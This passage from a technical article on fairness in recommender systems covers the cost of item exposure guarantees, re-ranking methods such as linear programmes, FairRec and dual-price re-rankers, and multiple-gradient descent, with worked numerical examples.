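The third row shows where the loss comes from. With 100 users, song 1 would have a total relevance of 18 if everyone heard it, with 9 coming from its ten fans and 9 from the 90 people who barely like it. Playing each song only to its fans would therefore achieve 50% of the possible total for song 1 and 99% for song 2. To bring both songs to the same level (66%), the platform has to play song 1 to the other 90 people about a third of the time.

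The proof extends this reasoning to longer catalogues. Under the strongest guarantee, all items must have the same utility, because otherwise the platform could raise the minimum by moving exposure from better-off items to the others. Suppose the items are sorted from the first type's favourite to the second type's favourite. The best policy cuts this list at one point and shows each type only the items on its own side, except that at most one item, at the cut, goes to both. As one type becomes more common, the cut moves so that this type sees more of the catalogue, including items it likes less. The larger group therefore bears the loss, while in the two-song example the minority always hears its favourite.

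Greenwood and colleagues conclude that platforms should apply item guarantees to the whole population of users rather than separately within sub-markets. If a music service guaranteed every jazz song exposure among jazz fans alone, it would apply the guarantee to users with similar tastes, who lose the most from it.

### New users

The results so far assume that the platform knows every user's preferences. It has no data on a new user, so a natural guess is the average of existing users' preferences. Theorem 4 shows that an item guarantee can make the consequences of this guess much worse.

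Suppose a service has 100 listeners and three songs, one metal, one folk and one ambient. Forty listeners are known metal fans and 40 are known folk fans. Each fan values the song in their favorite genre at 1, the ambient song at 0.02 and the remaining song at 0.01. The other 20 listeners are new. Half of them are metal fans and half are folk fans, but the service can't tell which, so it estimates that each would value the metal and folk songs at 0.505 apiece and the ambient song at 0.02.

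| Policy | Known fans' utility | New listeners' actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 1 | 0.51 |
| 90% of the strongest guarantee | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Strongest guarantee | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Strongest guarantee, with everyone's tastes known | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With no guarantee, the service picks metal or folk at random for each new listener and is right half the time. Under the strongest guarantee, somebody has to hear the ambient song. Playing it to a known metal fan takes a listener worth 1 away from the metal song, while playing it to a new listener seems to lose only 0.505. The service therefore plays only the ambient song to new listeners, almost none of whom want it. Known fans do better than they would if the service knew everyone's tastes, because more of the ambient song's plays go to new listeners.

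Greenwood and colleagues define the price of misestimation as the share of the worst-off user's utility lost to such errors. In the example, it is about 50% with no guarantee and 96% with the strongest one. They prove in Theorem 4 that, for users with opposite tastes like these, the price need not exceed 50% without a guarantee but can be arbitrarily close to 100% with the strongest one. The result requires known users to make up a large enough share of the population.

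Maximising the worst-off user's utility doesn't protect the new listeners, because the strongest producer guarantee leaves only one way to serve them. In the example, lowering the guarantee to 90% of full strength lets the service play new listeners metal or folk more than half the time, and their utility rises from 0.02 to 0.28.

Greenwood and colleagues cite an algorithm by Liu and Burke that deliberately gives less popular items to users whose preferences seem flexible. They also cite a later argument by Farastu, Mattei and Burke that this gives users a reason to pretend to be pickier than they are. Theorem 4 raises a different problem, which is that a new user may look flexible only because the platform knows nothing about them.

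### A test with arXiv papers

To see how large these effects are in practice, Greenwood and colleagues used 14,307 computer science papers from 2020 as items and 20,512 authors as users. They estimated each author's interest in a paper by comparing the words in its abstract with those in the author's earlier papers and taking the closest match. These scores carried information about taste, averaging 0.124 for papers that an author went on to cite and 0.041 for papers that the author didn't cite.

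Each run used 200 random papers and 500 random authors, and the researchers computed the best policy for 50 values of γ. On average over ten runs, the worst-off user lost little until γ reached about 0.9, after which the loss rose steeply. The researchers then sorted the authors into 41 clusters with similar interests and repeated the test within single clusters of about 500. Users in these more uniform groups lost more from item guarantees, as expected from Theorem 3.

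The shape of the curve may matter more to a platform than its end point. The price of fairness is defined as the loss to users at γ = 1, but most of that loss in this test came from the last tenth of the guarantee, which few platforms would insist on. The test used research papers, a field with many specialised interests. The curve could be much steeper from the start on a service where most people want the same few hits.

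To simulate new users, the test hid the data of a random 10% of the authors and assigned them the average tastes of everyone else. On average, item guarantees didn't increase the price of misestimation, and the utility gap between the misjudged and correctly judged cases was smaller near γ = 1 than with no guarantee. This is hardly reassuring, because the worst-off misjudged users were already getting such poor recommendations that the guarantee could barely make them worse, while it substantially lowered the utility they would have had if the system had known their tastes.

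Greenwood and colleagues repeated the tests with smaller samples of 20 papers and 40 authors. The effect of similar tastes persisted when they replaced the minimum with two other fairness measures and when they let items benefit equally from exposure to any reader. The finding about new users was less stable, because the price of misestimation rose under both alternative fairness measures when the guarantee was close to its strongest. The extreme harm in Theorem 4 may be rare, but the arXiv test doesn't rule out some extra harm from very strict guarantees.

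### What changes with longer lists

Both the theorems and the arXiv test assume one recommendation per user, while real platforms usually show many. Seputis and colleagues tested lists of one, five and ten items on MovieLens film ratings, Amazon reviews and a simulated market. They guaranteed every item a fraction γ of the highest minimum exposure possible and measured the average user's utility, not the worst-off user's.

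When each user was recommended one item, average user utility barely changed as γ rose. With ten items per user, it was 15–25% lower under the full guarantee than with no guarantee, depending on the dataset.

An exposure guarantee that causes users no loss when lists are short can cause a substantial loss when lists are longer. In a small example, four listeners each have a different favourite among four songs, A to D, and value it at 1. A is a hit, so the three listeners with other favourites value it at 0.8. Each listener values the remaining songs at 0.2.

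- With one slot per listener, everyone gets their favourite and each song has one listener. Equal exposure costs nothing.
- With two slots, the best lists add A to everyone else's favourite. Total relevance is 6.6, but A reaches all four listeners. Equal exposure would give each song two listeners, so two people have to hear a song worth 0.2 in place of the hit, and total relevance falls to 5.4, a loss of 18%.

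A weaker guarantee can still be free. If each song needs only one listener, half the maximum, the best lists already satisfy it.

Seputis and colleagues give a similar explanation. If tastes are diverse, an obscure item is nearly always close to a top choice for someone, so a platform with one slot per user can recommend it to that person with little loss of relevance. After the first slot, lists contain items that users like less, and the relevance that users give up adds up across the slots. This can't fully explain a larger *percentage* loss, though, because the relevance of the original list also adds up across the slots. The size of the guarantee probably matters too. With equal numbers of users and items, a full guarantee requires one listener per song when lists have one slot, but ten different listeners per song when they have ten, and an obscure song may have only one fan.

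Simple arithmetic may also explain part of the one-item result. The MovieLens data has 943 users and 1,680 films, so if each user is shown one film, at least 737 films are shown to no one. The highest possible minimum exposure is then 0, and even a "full" guarantee doesn't constrain the recommendations. If Seputis and colleagues ran the one-item test on all of this data, the guarantee could not have made users worse off. The Amazon and simulated datasets have as many items as users, so their flat curves are better evidence.

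The contrast with the arXiv test is also smaller than it looks. Greenwood and colleagues found a steep loss for users near γ = 1, even with one item per user, because they tracked the worst-off user, whose losses an average can hide. Seputis and colleagues also found large differences behind their averages, with disadvantaged groups receiving 20–40% less relevance than advantaged ones when they optimised average or worst-case individual utility. Optimising conditional value at risk, which focuses on the worst-off groups, narrowed the differences.

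Their model also assumes that users pay equal attention to every slot in a list, so it can't show whether a platform could limit users' losses by placing guaranteed items lower down, or how much exposure those items would then actually get. All the experiments were offline, so no real user saw the recommendations.

### Can exposure guarantees pay for themselves?

Users' losses might matter less to a platform if exposure guarantees increased sales. Seputis and colleagues simulated a market in which users bought items from their lists at random and each item had limited stock. Guarantees often increased the share of stock that sold, because they moved exposure away from items that would otherwise have sold out early. Moderate guarantees, with γ between about 0.3 and 0.6, could also raise the total value of sales.

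The first result is plausible for second-hand clothes or hotel rooms, where recommending a sold-out item is useless, but it has little bearing on songs or films, which don't run out. The second result depends on the assumption that an item's value is inversely proportional to its popularity, so an item with a tenth of the popularity is worth ten times as much. Moving exposure to the less popular item then increases the total value of sales as long as the chance of a sale falls by less than 90%. Seputis and colleagues warn that the gain comes from this artificial pricing and isn't direct evidence about revenue on a real marketplace.

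*Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the cost of fairness in platform revenue. It maximises revenue subject to two guarantees: each item gets at least a fraction $\delta^I$ of what it would get under the allocation that is fairest to items, and each type of user gets at least a fraction $\delta^U$ of the utility of their ideal recommendation. The price of fairness is the share of the maximum revenue without these guarantees that the platform gives up to meet them.

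They first show how badly the three sides' interests can conflict, using a market with one very popular item and one very profitable one. For example, suppose there are ten items and each user sees one. Everyone who sees item 1 buys it, and each sale earns the platform €1. Only 10% of viewers buy item 2, but each sale earns €100. The other eight items also sell to 10% of viewers, and each sale earns €1. A user's utility is the chance that they buy the item they see.

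| Whom the policy favours | What it shows | Expected revenue per visit | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Always item 2 | €10.00 | 0.10 |
| The items | All ten equally often | €1.18 | 0.19 |
| The users | Always item 1 | €1.00 | 1.00 |

The policy that is best for the platform gives users a tenth of what they could have, and the policies that are best for items or users each reduce revenue by about 90%. Nine of the ten items get no exposure under the policy that is best for the platform or the one that is best for users.

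In less extreme markets, the cost depends on how far the most profitable policy already satisfies the guarantees. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit:

$$\text{price of fairness} \ \le\ H \times (\text{largest shortfall})$$

The largest shortfall is the biggest gap between what an item or user type is due and what it gets under the revenue-maximising policy. *H* is a constant that depends on the market and its constraints. If there is no shortfall, fairness does not reduce revenue. Otherwise, *H* may be large, so the formula is more useful for identifying the source of the revenue loss than for predicting its size. The formula is also linked to Theorem 3, because when tastes are diverse, the most profitable recommendations may already be spread across many items.

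Chen and colleagues then used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery to simulate a shop with 30 products and five types of user. The shop showed each visitor up to three products. Two earlier methods for two-sided fairness, FairRec and TFROM, reduced revenue by about 38%. The researchers' own method kept the loss within 10% when both guarantees were set to 0.2.

FairRec and TFROM are designed to give items near-equal exposure and don't factor in revenue, while a setting of 0.2 guarantees each item only a fifth of what it would earn under the fairest allocation. Most of the difference in revenue could come from this weaker guarantee, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method achieves the same fairness with less lost revenue. The revenue per sale was also set at random for each product, between 0.5 and 1.5 units, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in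 a shop with real prices.

Revenue losses grew roughly linearly with the item guarantee, without the range seen in the arXiv test where raising the guarantee caused little loss. The user guarantee had almost no effect on revenue until it was close to its maximum, because the products users liked best in this market were mostly also the ones that earned the most. Chen and colleagues suggest that a platform measure how its own revenue responds to each guarantee with A/B tests, in which it raises a guarantee slightly for a random group of visitors and compares the revenue with everyone else's.

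## How is exposure shared out after relevance has been scored?

A platform that promises every producer, for example, at least 5% of the exposure must still work out which rankings to show. Re-ranking methods compute these rankings from the model's relevance scores without changing the scores.

The main obstacle is the number of possible orders. Ten items can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and a randomised ranking policy has to assign a probability to each.

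### A linear programme for exposure

Singh and Joachims get around this by describing a policy with a much smaller table. Expected relevance and exposure depend only on how often each item lands in each position, so the table needs one entry $P_{ij}$ for the probability that item *i* takes position *j*. Ten items need only 100 entries. If $u_i$ is the relevance of item *i* and $v_j$ is the weight of position *j*, the best policy solves

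$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j} u_i\,P_{ij}\,v_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=1,\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=1,\quad 0\le P_{ij}\le 1$$

The two sums ensure that every position holds one item and every item has one position. The unknowns are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added up, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly.

A fairness rule fits in as long as it is linear too. An item's exposure is $\sum_j P_{ij}v_j$, so a platform can require two groups to have the same average exposure:

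$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_j P_{ij}v_j \;=\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\sum_j P_{ij}v_j$$

Requiring each group's average exposure divided by its average relevance to be equal makes exposure proportional to merit. If each item's exposure is first multiplied by its relevance, the same rule makes expected clicks proportional to merit.

The solution is a table of probabilities, but users need to see actual rankings. The Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem guarantees that any such table is a weighted mixture of ordinary rankings. Suppose the solver returns this table for three songs:

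| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Song B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Song C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The order A-B-C uses the entries 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The smallest is 0.5, so this order gets a probability of 50%, and 0.5 is subtracted from all three entries. Repeating the step with the remaining values gives B-A-C 30% and C-B-A 20%, which brings every entry in the table to zero. The platform then draws one of the three orders for each user. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order.

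In their example with six job applicants, requiring equal average exposure for men and women lowered DCG (the discounted relevance before normalisation) by 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031. But this rule ignores relevance, so if the three women had relevances of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the programme would produce the same policy and DCG would fall by about 21%.

Making exposure proportional to relevance avoids that problem, but the programme has no solution when an item deserves more exposure than the top slot can give it. Group rules also do not address inequality within each group, unless the platform treats every item as its own group.

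The size of the problem is another difficulty. A rule that covers a producer's exposure across the whole platform needs a table of items by positions for each user, so 1,000 users with 100 candidate items each means 10 million unknowns. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) keeps only the positions that users will see, which reduces this to 1 million for ten-item lists. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) searches directly over the exposures that a set of items can receive, which takes one number per item instead of a full table.

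### Taking turns

*FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) uses a much simpler procedure, which treats each item as a producer. With *m* users, *k* slots per user and *n* items, the most slots that every item can be guaranteed is *mk*/*n*, rounded down.

1. Put that many copies of each item into a pool.
2. Go round the users in a fixed order, giving each one the most relevant item in the pool that isn't already on their list. Stop when the pool is empty or the next user can't receive anything new.
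3. Fill any remaining slots with the users' favourites, with no limit on copies.

In the earlier example, four listeners have two slots each. Each has a different favourite among songs A to D, and the hit, A, is the second choice of the other three. The floor is two listeners per song. In the first round, everyone gets their favourite. In the second, A's fan might get C, B's fan gets A, and C's fan might get B. Only D is still below the floor, but D's fan already has it, so the procedure moves on to step 3 and gives D's fan song A. This leaves D with one listener instead of two.

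Patro and colleagues prove that at most *k* items can miss the full floor in this way, and that each of these appears on at least one list. They also prove that the lists are always envy-free up to one item. A user who is later in the order picks before any earlier user picks again. The later user therefore values each of their own picks at least as much as the earlier user's next one, and can envy only the earlier user's first pick.

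FairRec was tested on Google reviews of 855 New York businesses by 11,172 users, and on Last.fm data with 17,632 artists and 1,892 users. With ordinary 20-item lists, the less visible half of the producers got between 5% and 32% of the exposure, depending on the dataset and scoring method. FairRec kept users' utility close to that of ordinary lists. On average, producers lost at most 20% of their exposure, counting those that gained as losing nothing. The Last.fm test was fairly undemanding because there were only about two slots per artist, so the full floor guaranteed each artist two slots, compared with 261 for each business in the New York data.

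FairRec assumes that users pay equal attention to every slot. *TFROM* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives higher positions more weight and allows a producer to have many items. A producer's fair share of exposure can depend on either the number of its items or their total relevance. For users, fairness means that everyone's list has the same NDCG, so the method is designed to spread the loss of relevance evenly. One version handles all users at once, as in an email campaign, and another handles them as they arrive. On three datasets, TFROM was fairer to both users and producers than the methods it was compared with, and its recommendations were more relevant.

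Making exposure fairer to producers can also make recommendations fairer to users, although Wu and colleagues argue that it never can. Their claim holds at the start, when every user has the ideal list and an NDCG of 1. But if one user's NDCG has dropped to 0.8 and another's is still 1, giving the next under-exposed item to the second user can make outcomes more equal among users and among producers.

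*CPFair* (2022) puts both sides into one objective. Let $A_{ui}$ be 1 if item *i* is on user *u*'s new list and 0 otherwise, and let $s_{ui}$ be the relevance score. The method looks for lists of *K* items that maximise

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} s_{ui}A_{ui}\;-\;\lambda_1\,(\text{gap between user groups})\;-\;\lambda_2\,(\text{gap between producer groups})$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much relevance the platform will give up to narrow each gap. A larger study of the method, *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (2024), covered 128 cases on eight datasets. Combined fairness to users and producers improved in every case, usually with little loss of accuracy. The study also criticises earlier research for correcting unfairness on one side without measuring the effect on the other.

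### Putting a price on exposure

Many platforms can't plan everyone's lists together, because users arrive one at a time and expect an answer immediately. Online re-rankers handle this by adding a bonus to the scores of under-exposed producers' items and adjusting it as they go. For producer *p*, with bonus $\lambda_p$ and step size η, the rule is

$$\text{new score}_{ui}=s_{ui}+\lambda_{p(i)},\qquad \lambda_p\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_p+\eta\,(\text{floor}_p-\text{exposure}_p)\big)$$

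Suppose each visitor hears one song. Song A has a relevance of 0.80 for everyone, while song B has a relevance of 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 or 0.40, with a quarter of visitors at each level. The platform has promised B half the slots, and it updates the bonus after every 100 visitors with a step size of 0.3.

| Visitors | Bonus for B | B's share of slots | Average relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
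| 101–200 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.025 |
| 201–300 | 0.225 | 50% | 0.075 |

After 200 visitors the bonus is large enough, so it stops rising. The platform plays B to the half of the visitors who lose least by hearing it, without ever comparing visitors with each other.

In optimisation theory, λ is the dual variable for the exposure floor, and the update is a gradient step on the dual problem. It measures how much relevance the platform gives up for one more unit of exposure. The last visitors to get song B each lose 0.20 in relevance and the next ones would lose 0.30, so any bonus between 0.20 and 0.30 gives the same allocation.

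A visitor's loss depends partly on when they arrive. The first 100 visitors all heard their favourite, and after 300 visitors B still has only a quarter of the slots. For B to reach half by the end of the day, the bonus would have to rise further, and later visitors would make up the early shortfall by hearing B more often.

*P-MMF* (2023) uses dual prices to help the worst-off producer. Rather than setting a fixed floor, it adds a term to total relevance for the lowest exposure of any producer, measured relative to that producer's weight. Its prices have the opposite sign from those above, so a producer with a high price gets fewer recommendations. The method needs only one price per producer, however many items each has. It also uses momentum, which smooths the updates by blending each gradient with earlier ones. *LTP-MMF* (2023) extends *P-MMF* to systems that retrain on users' reactions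 to the systems' recommendations.

### Welfare functions

A platform that doesn't want to choose a floor can instead maximise a concave welfare function, in which each extra unit of a producer's exposure adds less welfare than the one before. If welfare is the sum of the logarithms of producers' exposure, raising one producer from 10 views to 20 adds 0.69, while raising another from 1,000 to 1,010 adds 0.01.

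Virginie Do and Nicolas Usunier developed methods of this kind for recommendation. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026) explain in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* that Do and colleagues judge a ranking policy by its generalised Lorenz curves, one for users and one for items. Each curve plots the running total of utilities sorted from smallest to largest. For the four producers in the section on measurement, exposure shares of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% give running totals of 5%, 15%, 40% and 100%. The merit-based shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%. The second curve is never lower, so no increasing concave welfare function that treats producers alike would rate the first allocation higher. A policy is fair in this framework if no other policy dominates its curves.

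A generalised Gini function chooses among the remaining policies by giving larger weights to worse-off producers:

$$W=\sum_j w_j\,e_{(j)},\qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

If the shares are ordered from smallest to largest and weighted 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the current allocation scores 40, the merit-based one 50 and the equal one 62.5. With equal weights, the score would depend only on total exposure. Putting all the weight on the smallest share would give the max-min rule.

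The Frank-Wolfe algorithm can optimise smooth welfare functions using nothing more complicated than sorting. At each step, it calculates how much welfare would rise if each producer got slightly more exposure, adds that amount to the producer's scores as a bonus, sorts every user's list, and mixes the result into the current policy. With logarithmic welfare, the bonus is inversely proportional to the producer's exposure. It therefore acts like a dual price, except that it shrinks gradually instead of stopping at a floor.

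Job and dating sites need a different objective, because the people in the lists also have preferences and limited time. Su, Bayoumi and Joachims (2021), in *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets*, model employers who read applications from the top of a pile and may stop at any point. Suppose five suitable candidates all apply to one famous employer, who reads the application in position *k* with probability 1/*k*. On average, 2.3 of them get a reply. If the site had sent each candidate to a different suitable employer, all five would have got one. Su and colleagues therefore optimise all the candidates' rankings together to maximise the expected number of matches.

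Tomita and Yokoyama find that maximising matches can leave some people with far fewer chances to be seen. They instead maximise Nash welfare, the product of people's expected numbers of matches. Under this rule, 3 matches for one person and 2 for another (product 6) are better than 5 and 1 (product 5), even though the total is lower. A match requires both people to apply, so the formula multiplies the two sides' policies and is no longer concave. The method therefore fixes one side's recommendations while improving the other's, then switches. This may not find the best overall solution, but in simulations and on data from a Japanese dating platform it almost eliminated envy and kept the number of matches competitive. Another parameter lets the platform trade off Nash welfare against total matches.

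### Adding revenue

Companies can use the same machinery for their own income. Nguyen, Dines and Krasnodebski (2017), in *A Multi-Objective Learning to re-Rank Approach to Optimize Online Marketplaces*, re-ranked Expedia's hotel results with a score of this form:

$$\log(\text{relevance})+\alpha\log(\text{price})+\beta\log\!\left(\frac{\text{commission}}{\text{price}}\right)$$

If α and β are both 1, this ranks hotels by expected commission, so a hotel with a 6% chance of a booking and a €20 commission ranks above one with a 10% chance and a €10 commission. The method learns a separate β for each hotel and search. To stay close to the ranking built for customers, it adds a penalty for every pair of hotels whose order it reverses.

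On 1.5 million searches from 2016, NDCG calculated from commissions rose by 16.7%, while NDCG calculated from clicks and bookings fell by 5.9%. An earlier Expedia method achieved the same gain, but its NDCG for clicks and bookings fell by 8.7%. These figures come from the data used for training, so the results on new searches could be worse. The commission figure also rises when lucrative hotels are placed near the top, even if nobody books them. Price is a poor measure of suppliers' interests because it favours expensive hotels.

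### Which re-ranker works best?

Comparisons depend heavily on the fairness measure. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics*, put many measures into one family. If $\bar v_g$ is group *g*'s share of total utility, then

$$f(t)=\operatorname{sign}(1-t)\Big(\sum_g \bar v_g^{\,1-t}\Big)^{1/t}$$

For example, *t* = −1 gives Jain's index multiplied by the number of groups. With shares of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, this is 2.3, meaning that utility is about as evenly spread as it would be among 2.3 equal groups. Large positive values of *t* give the most weight to the poorest groups, and large negative values to the richest. The paper's overall score, elastic fairness (EF), averages these measures over a wide range of *t*, and higher scores are better.

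The name comes from an analogy with tax. When a government taxes bread, shops can pass most of the tax on to customers, because they will keep buying it. Demand for diamonds is more elastic, meaning that it responds more to price, so jewellers bear more of the tax. Xu and colleagues compare producer fairness to a tax on popular groups, part of which is passed on to users as less relevant lists. They measure elasticity by how much one group's utility changes when another's does.

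The re-ranker ElasticRank gives each group a bonus based on how far its utility falls below that of an "anchor" group with fairly high utility. With *t* = 2 and an anchor utility of 10, a group with a utility of 2 gets a bonus of 0.1, a group with 5 gets 0.004, and a group with 20 loses about 0.0001. ElasticRank computes the bonus directly from a formula, so it ran about a hundred times faster than P-MMF.

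*The Attention Market* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, suggests that such comparisons are fragile. They tested online re-rankers in more than 20 settings, using seven datasets and three scoring models, and the order of the methods kept changing. The table shows both papers' results for ten-item lists on Steam, with game publishers as the groups. Welf is a two-sided welfare method that uses Frank-Wolfe.

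| Method | NDCG, 2025 | EF, 2025 | EF, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairRec | 0.967 | −1.97 | – |
| Welf | 0.978 | −1.02 | – |
| CPFair | 0.991 | −1.57 | −12.80 |
| P-MMF | 0.989 | −0.92 | −26.33 |
| ElasticRank | 0.995 | −0.83 | −4.95 |
| ManifoldRank | – | – | −3.40 |

P-MMF was fairer than CPFair in a 2025 comparison but much less fair in a 2026 one, where NDCG was above 0.99 for every method. The 2025 comparison scored items with matrix factorisation, which represents users and items as lists of numbers, while the 2026 one used a neural network that processes each user's history in order. Choosing a re-ranker from published results is therefore risky without testing it on the platform's own scores.

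*The Attention Market* gives the dual prices above an economic interpretation. It treats online re-ranking as a market in which users spend limited attention and each group of items has a price. A higher price reduces users' demand for a group's exposure and makes the group's providers willing to supply more. At the equilibrium price, and under certain assumptions, showing each user the items with the highest score minus price also maximises total relevance minus the fairness penalty.

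The paper's own method, ManifoldRank, also adjusts the price for each user. The adjustment is larger when a user's scores are spread evenly over many items and smaller when a few items stand out, because a user with broad tastes should lose less from a substitution. ManifoldRank had the best fairness score in 41 of 42 comparisons. The paper presents the adjustment as a practical approximation that doesn't follow strictly from its theory. The adjustment could also work badly for new users, whose tastes may only look broad.

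In both papers, NDCG compares the new list with the model's own scores. A result of 0.99 means the list keeps 99% of the *predicted* relevance, which is only weak evidence of whether users would like it.

### Letting items make their case

An unknown item may have a low score only because the model has little evidence about it. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriRec, which tries to supply more evidence through language-model agents, programs that combine a language model with instructions and stored notes. An item agent writes a short pitch for a particular user, for example stressing a CD player's sound quality to a musician and its simple controls to an older person. A user agent scores all the pitches from 0 to 10, and an ordinary re-ranking formula combines those scores with each item's expected clicks and a fairness term. The platform still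 controls exposure, and items can't bid for it.

The tests used 2,000 users from each of four datasets (Amazon CDs, Amazon films, Goodreads and Steam). They measured accuracy by whether the system ranked an item the user had chosen above nine plausible alternatives. TriRec had the highest NDCG on all four datasets, and the gain was statistically significant on three. On Goodreads, it scored 0.635, against 0.543 for the next best method.

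A separate test on the CD data, with 50 candidates per user, measured how often items with no exposure in the training data reached the top ten. These items received 5.68% of top-ten exposure when the user agent saw only the raw item data, 7.62% with a general pitch and 8.16% with a personalised one, so most of the gain came from having a well-written description. Personalised pitches raised the scores of suitable and unsuitable items almost equally and didn't significantly improve accuracy over general ones.

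Pitches also create a reason to exaggerate. An audit found strong exaggeration in 8.5% of the CD pitches and 17% of the film pitches. Restricting the agents to facts in the catalogue cut these rates to 0.5% and 2%, and kept about 90% of the accuracy gain for unseen items. Gong and colleagues didn't test deliberate manipulation by sellers. Speed is another obstacle, since writing and scoring 50 pitches took 17.5 seconds per user, while re-ranking took less than a hundredth of a second.

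TriRec's fairness term also has an unusual target. TriRec sorts items into eight popularity groups and tries to match each group's past share of exposure. This can stop inequality from growing, but it treats the existing inequality as fair.

### When the scores are wrong

The linear programme and FairRec need no retraining, and both come with proofs. But the proofs are about the relevance scores, so if the scores are wrong, a policy can satisfy every constraint and still serve people badly. Singh and Joachims assume that the true relevances are known, and Su and colleagues assume accurate estimates.

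Optimisation can make the problem worse, because it favours substitutions whose losses are underestimated. Suppose the real loss from hearing song B instead of song A is 0.20 for every visitor, but the model estimates 0.10 for half of them and 0.30 for the rest. A re-ranker that has to give B half the slots will show it to the visitors with the low estimates. Their average estimated loss will be 0.10, half the real loss.

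*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) builds the model's uncertainty into the linear programme. If there is a 45% chance that B is better than A, full fairness requires B to rank above A at least 45% of the time. This prevents a small, possibly accidental difference in scores from deciding every ranking. But the platform needs reliable uncertainty estimates, which are hardest to get for new users and unseen items. Another option is to train the scoring model through the linear programme.

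## How does multiple-gradient descent find a step that helps every objective?

A platform can build fairness into training instead of re-ranking. It writes each goal as a loss, a number that falls as results improve, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower all the losses.

The gradient of a loss points towards higher values, so gradient descent steps the opposite way. If $g_i$ is the gradient of loss *i*, a step of size η against a direction *d* changes that loss by approximately

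$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta\; g_i\cdot d$$

The dot product $g_i\cdot d$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is the rate at which the step reduces loss *i*, and a negative value means the loss increases.

### Conflicting gradients

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting if their dot product is negative, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart. In a model with two parameters, an accuracy gradient of (2, 0) and a fairness gradient of (−1, 1) have a dot product of −2, so a descent step on either loss alone makes the other worse.

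Averaging the two gradients gives (0.5, 0.5), which improves accuracy at a rate of 1 but fairness at a rate of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Based on the gradients, a small step with equal weights is therefore not expected to improve fairness.

Conflict between gradients isn't always harmful because, as Yu and colleagues note, the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the average loss. In their account, conflict does harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the losses curve sharply. A step then lowers the dominant loss less than the gradient predicts and raises the other loss more. Conflict also matters to a platform that has promised something to both users and producers, because the average loss can fall while one side's loss never improves.

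### The shortest vector

Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, showed how to find a better step without choosing any weights in advance. Their method looks for the step *v* that solves

$$\min_v\ \Big[\max_i\ g_i\cdot v + \tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term is the change in whichever loss does worst, and the second keeps the step short. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, starts from geometry instead. All the weighted averages of the gradients form a shape called their convex hull, which is a line segment for two gradients and usually a triangle for three. MGDA finds the point of this shape that is closest to the origin, or in other words the shortest vector:

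$$d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i, \quad\text{with the } \alpha_i \text{ that minimise } \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to } \alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

The two methods give the same step. Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018) explain in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization* that the solution of the first problem is always minus a weighted average of the gradients, with the weights from the second problem.

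In the example, let α be the weight on accuracy. The average is then (3α − 1, 1 − α), and its squared length is 10α² − 8α + 2, which is smallest at α = 0.4. This gives the direction (0.2, 0.6), which improves accuracy at a rate of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and fairness at a rate of −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4.

A short argument shows why this always works. Suppose we move from *d* a small fraction *t* of the way towards one of the gradients, $g_i$. The new point is still in the convex hull, and its squared length is

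$$\lVert d + t(g_i-d)\rVert^2 = \lVert d\rVert^2 + 2t\,(g_i\cdot d-\lVert d\rVert^2) + t^2\lVert g_i-d\rVert^2$$

For very small *t*, the last term is negligible, so a negative bracket in the middle term would put the new point closer to the origin than *d*. That is impossible because *d* is the shortest vector. So $g_i\cdot d$ is at least $\lVert d\rVert^2$ for every loss, and unless *d* is zero, a small enough step against *d* lowers every loss. Losses with a positive weight all fall at a rate of exactly $\lVert d\rVert^2$, which is 0.4 in the example.

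The step has to be small enough because a long one can overshoot. The algorithm that Fliege and colleagues analyse tries a step of size 1 and halves it until every loss falls sufficiently. In the worst case, getting the length of *d* below ε takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², the same as for gradient descent on a single loss. Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted MGDA to deep neural networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. They don't check each step in this way, so a step can still raise a loss.

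### Computing the weights

For two objectives, Sener and Koltun give the best weight on the first as

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2}$$

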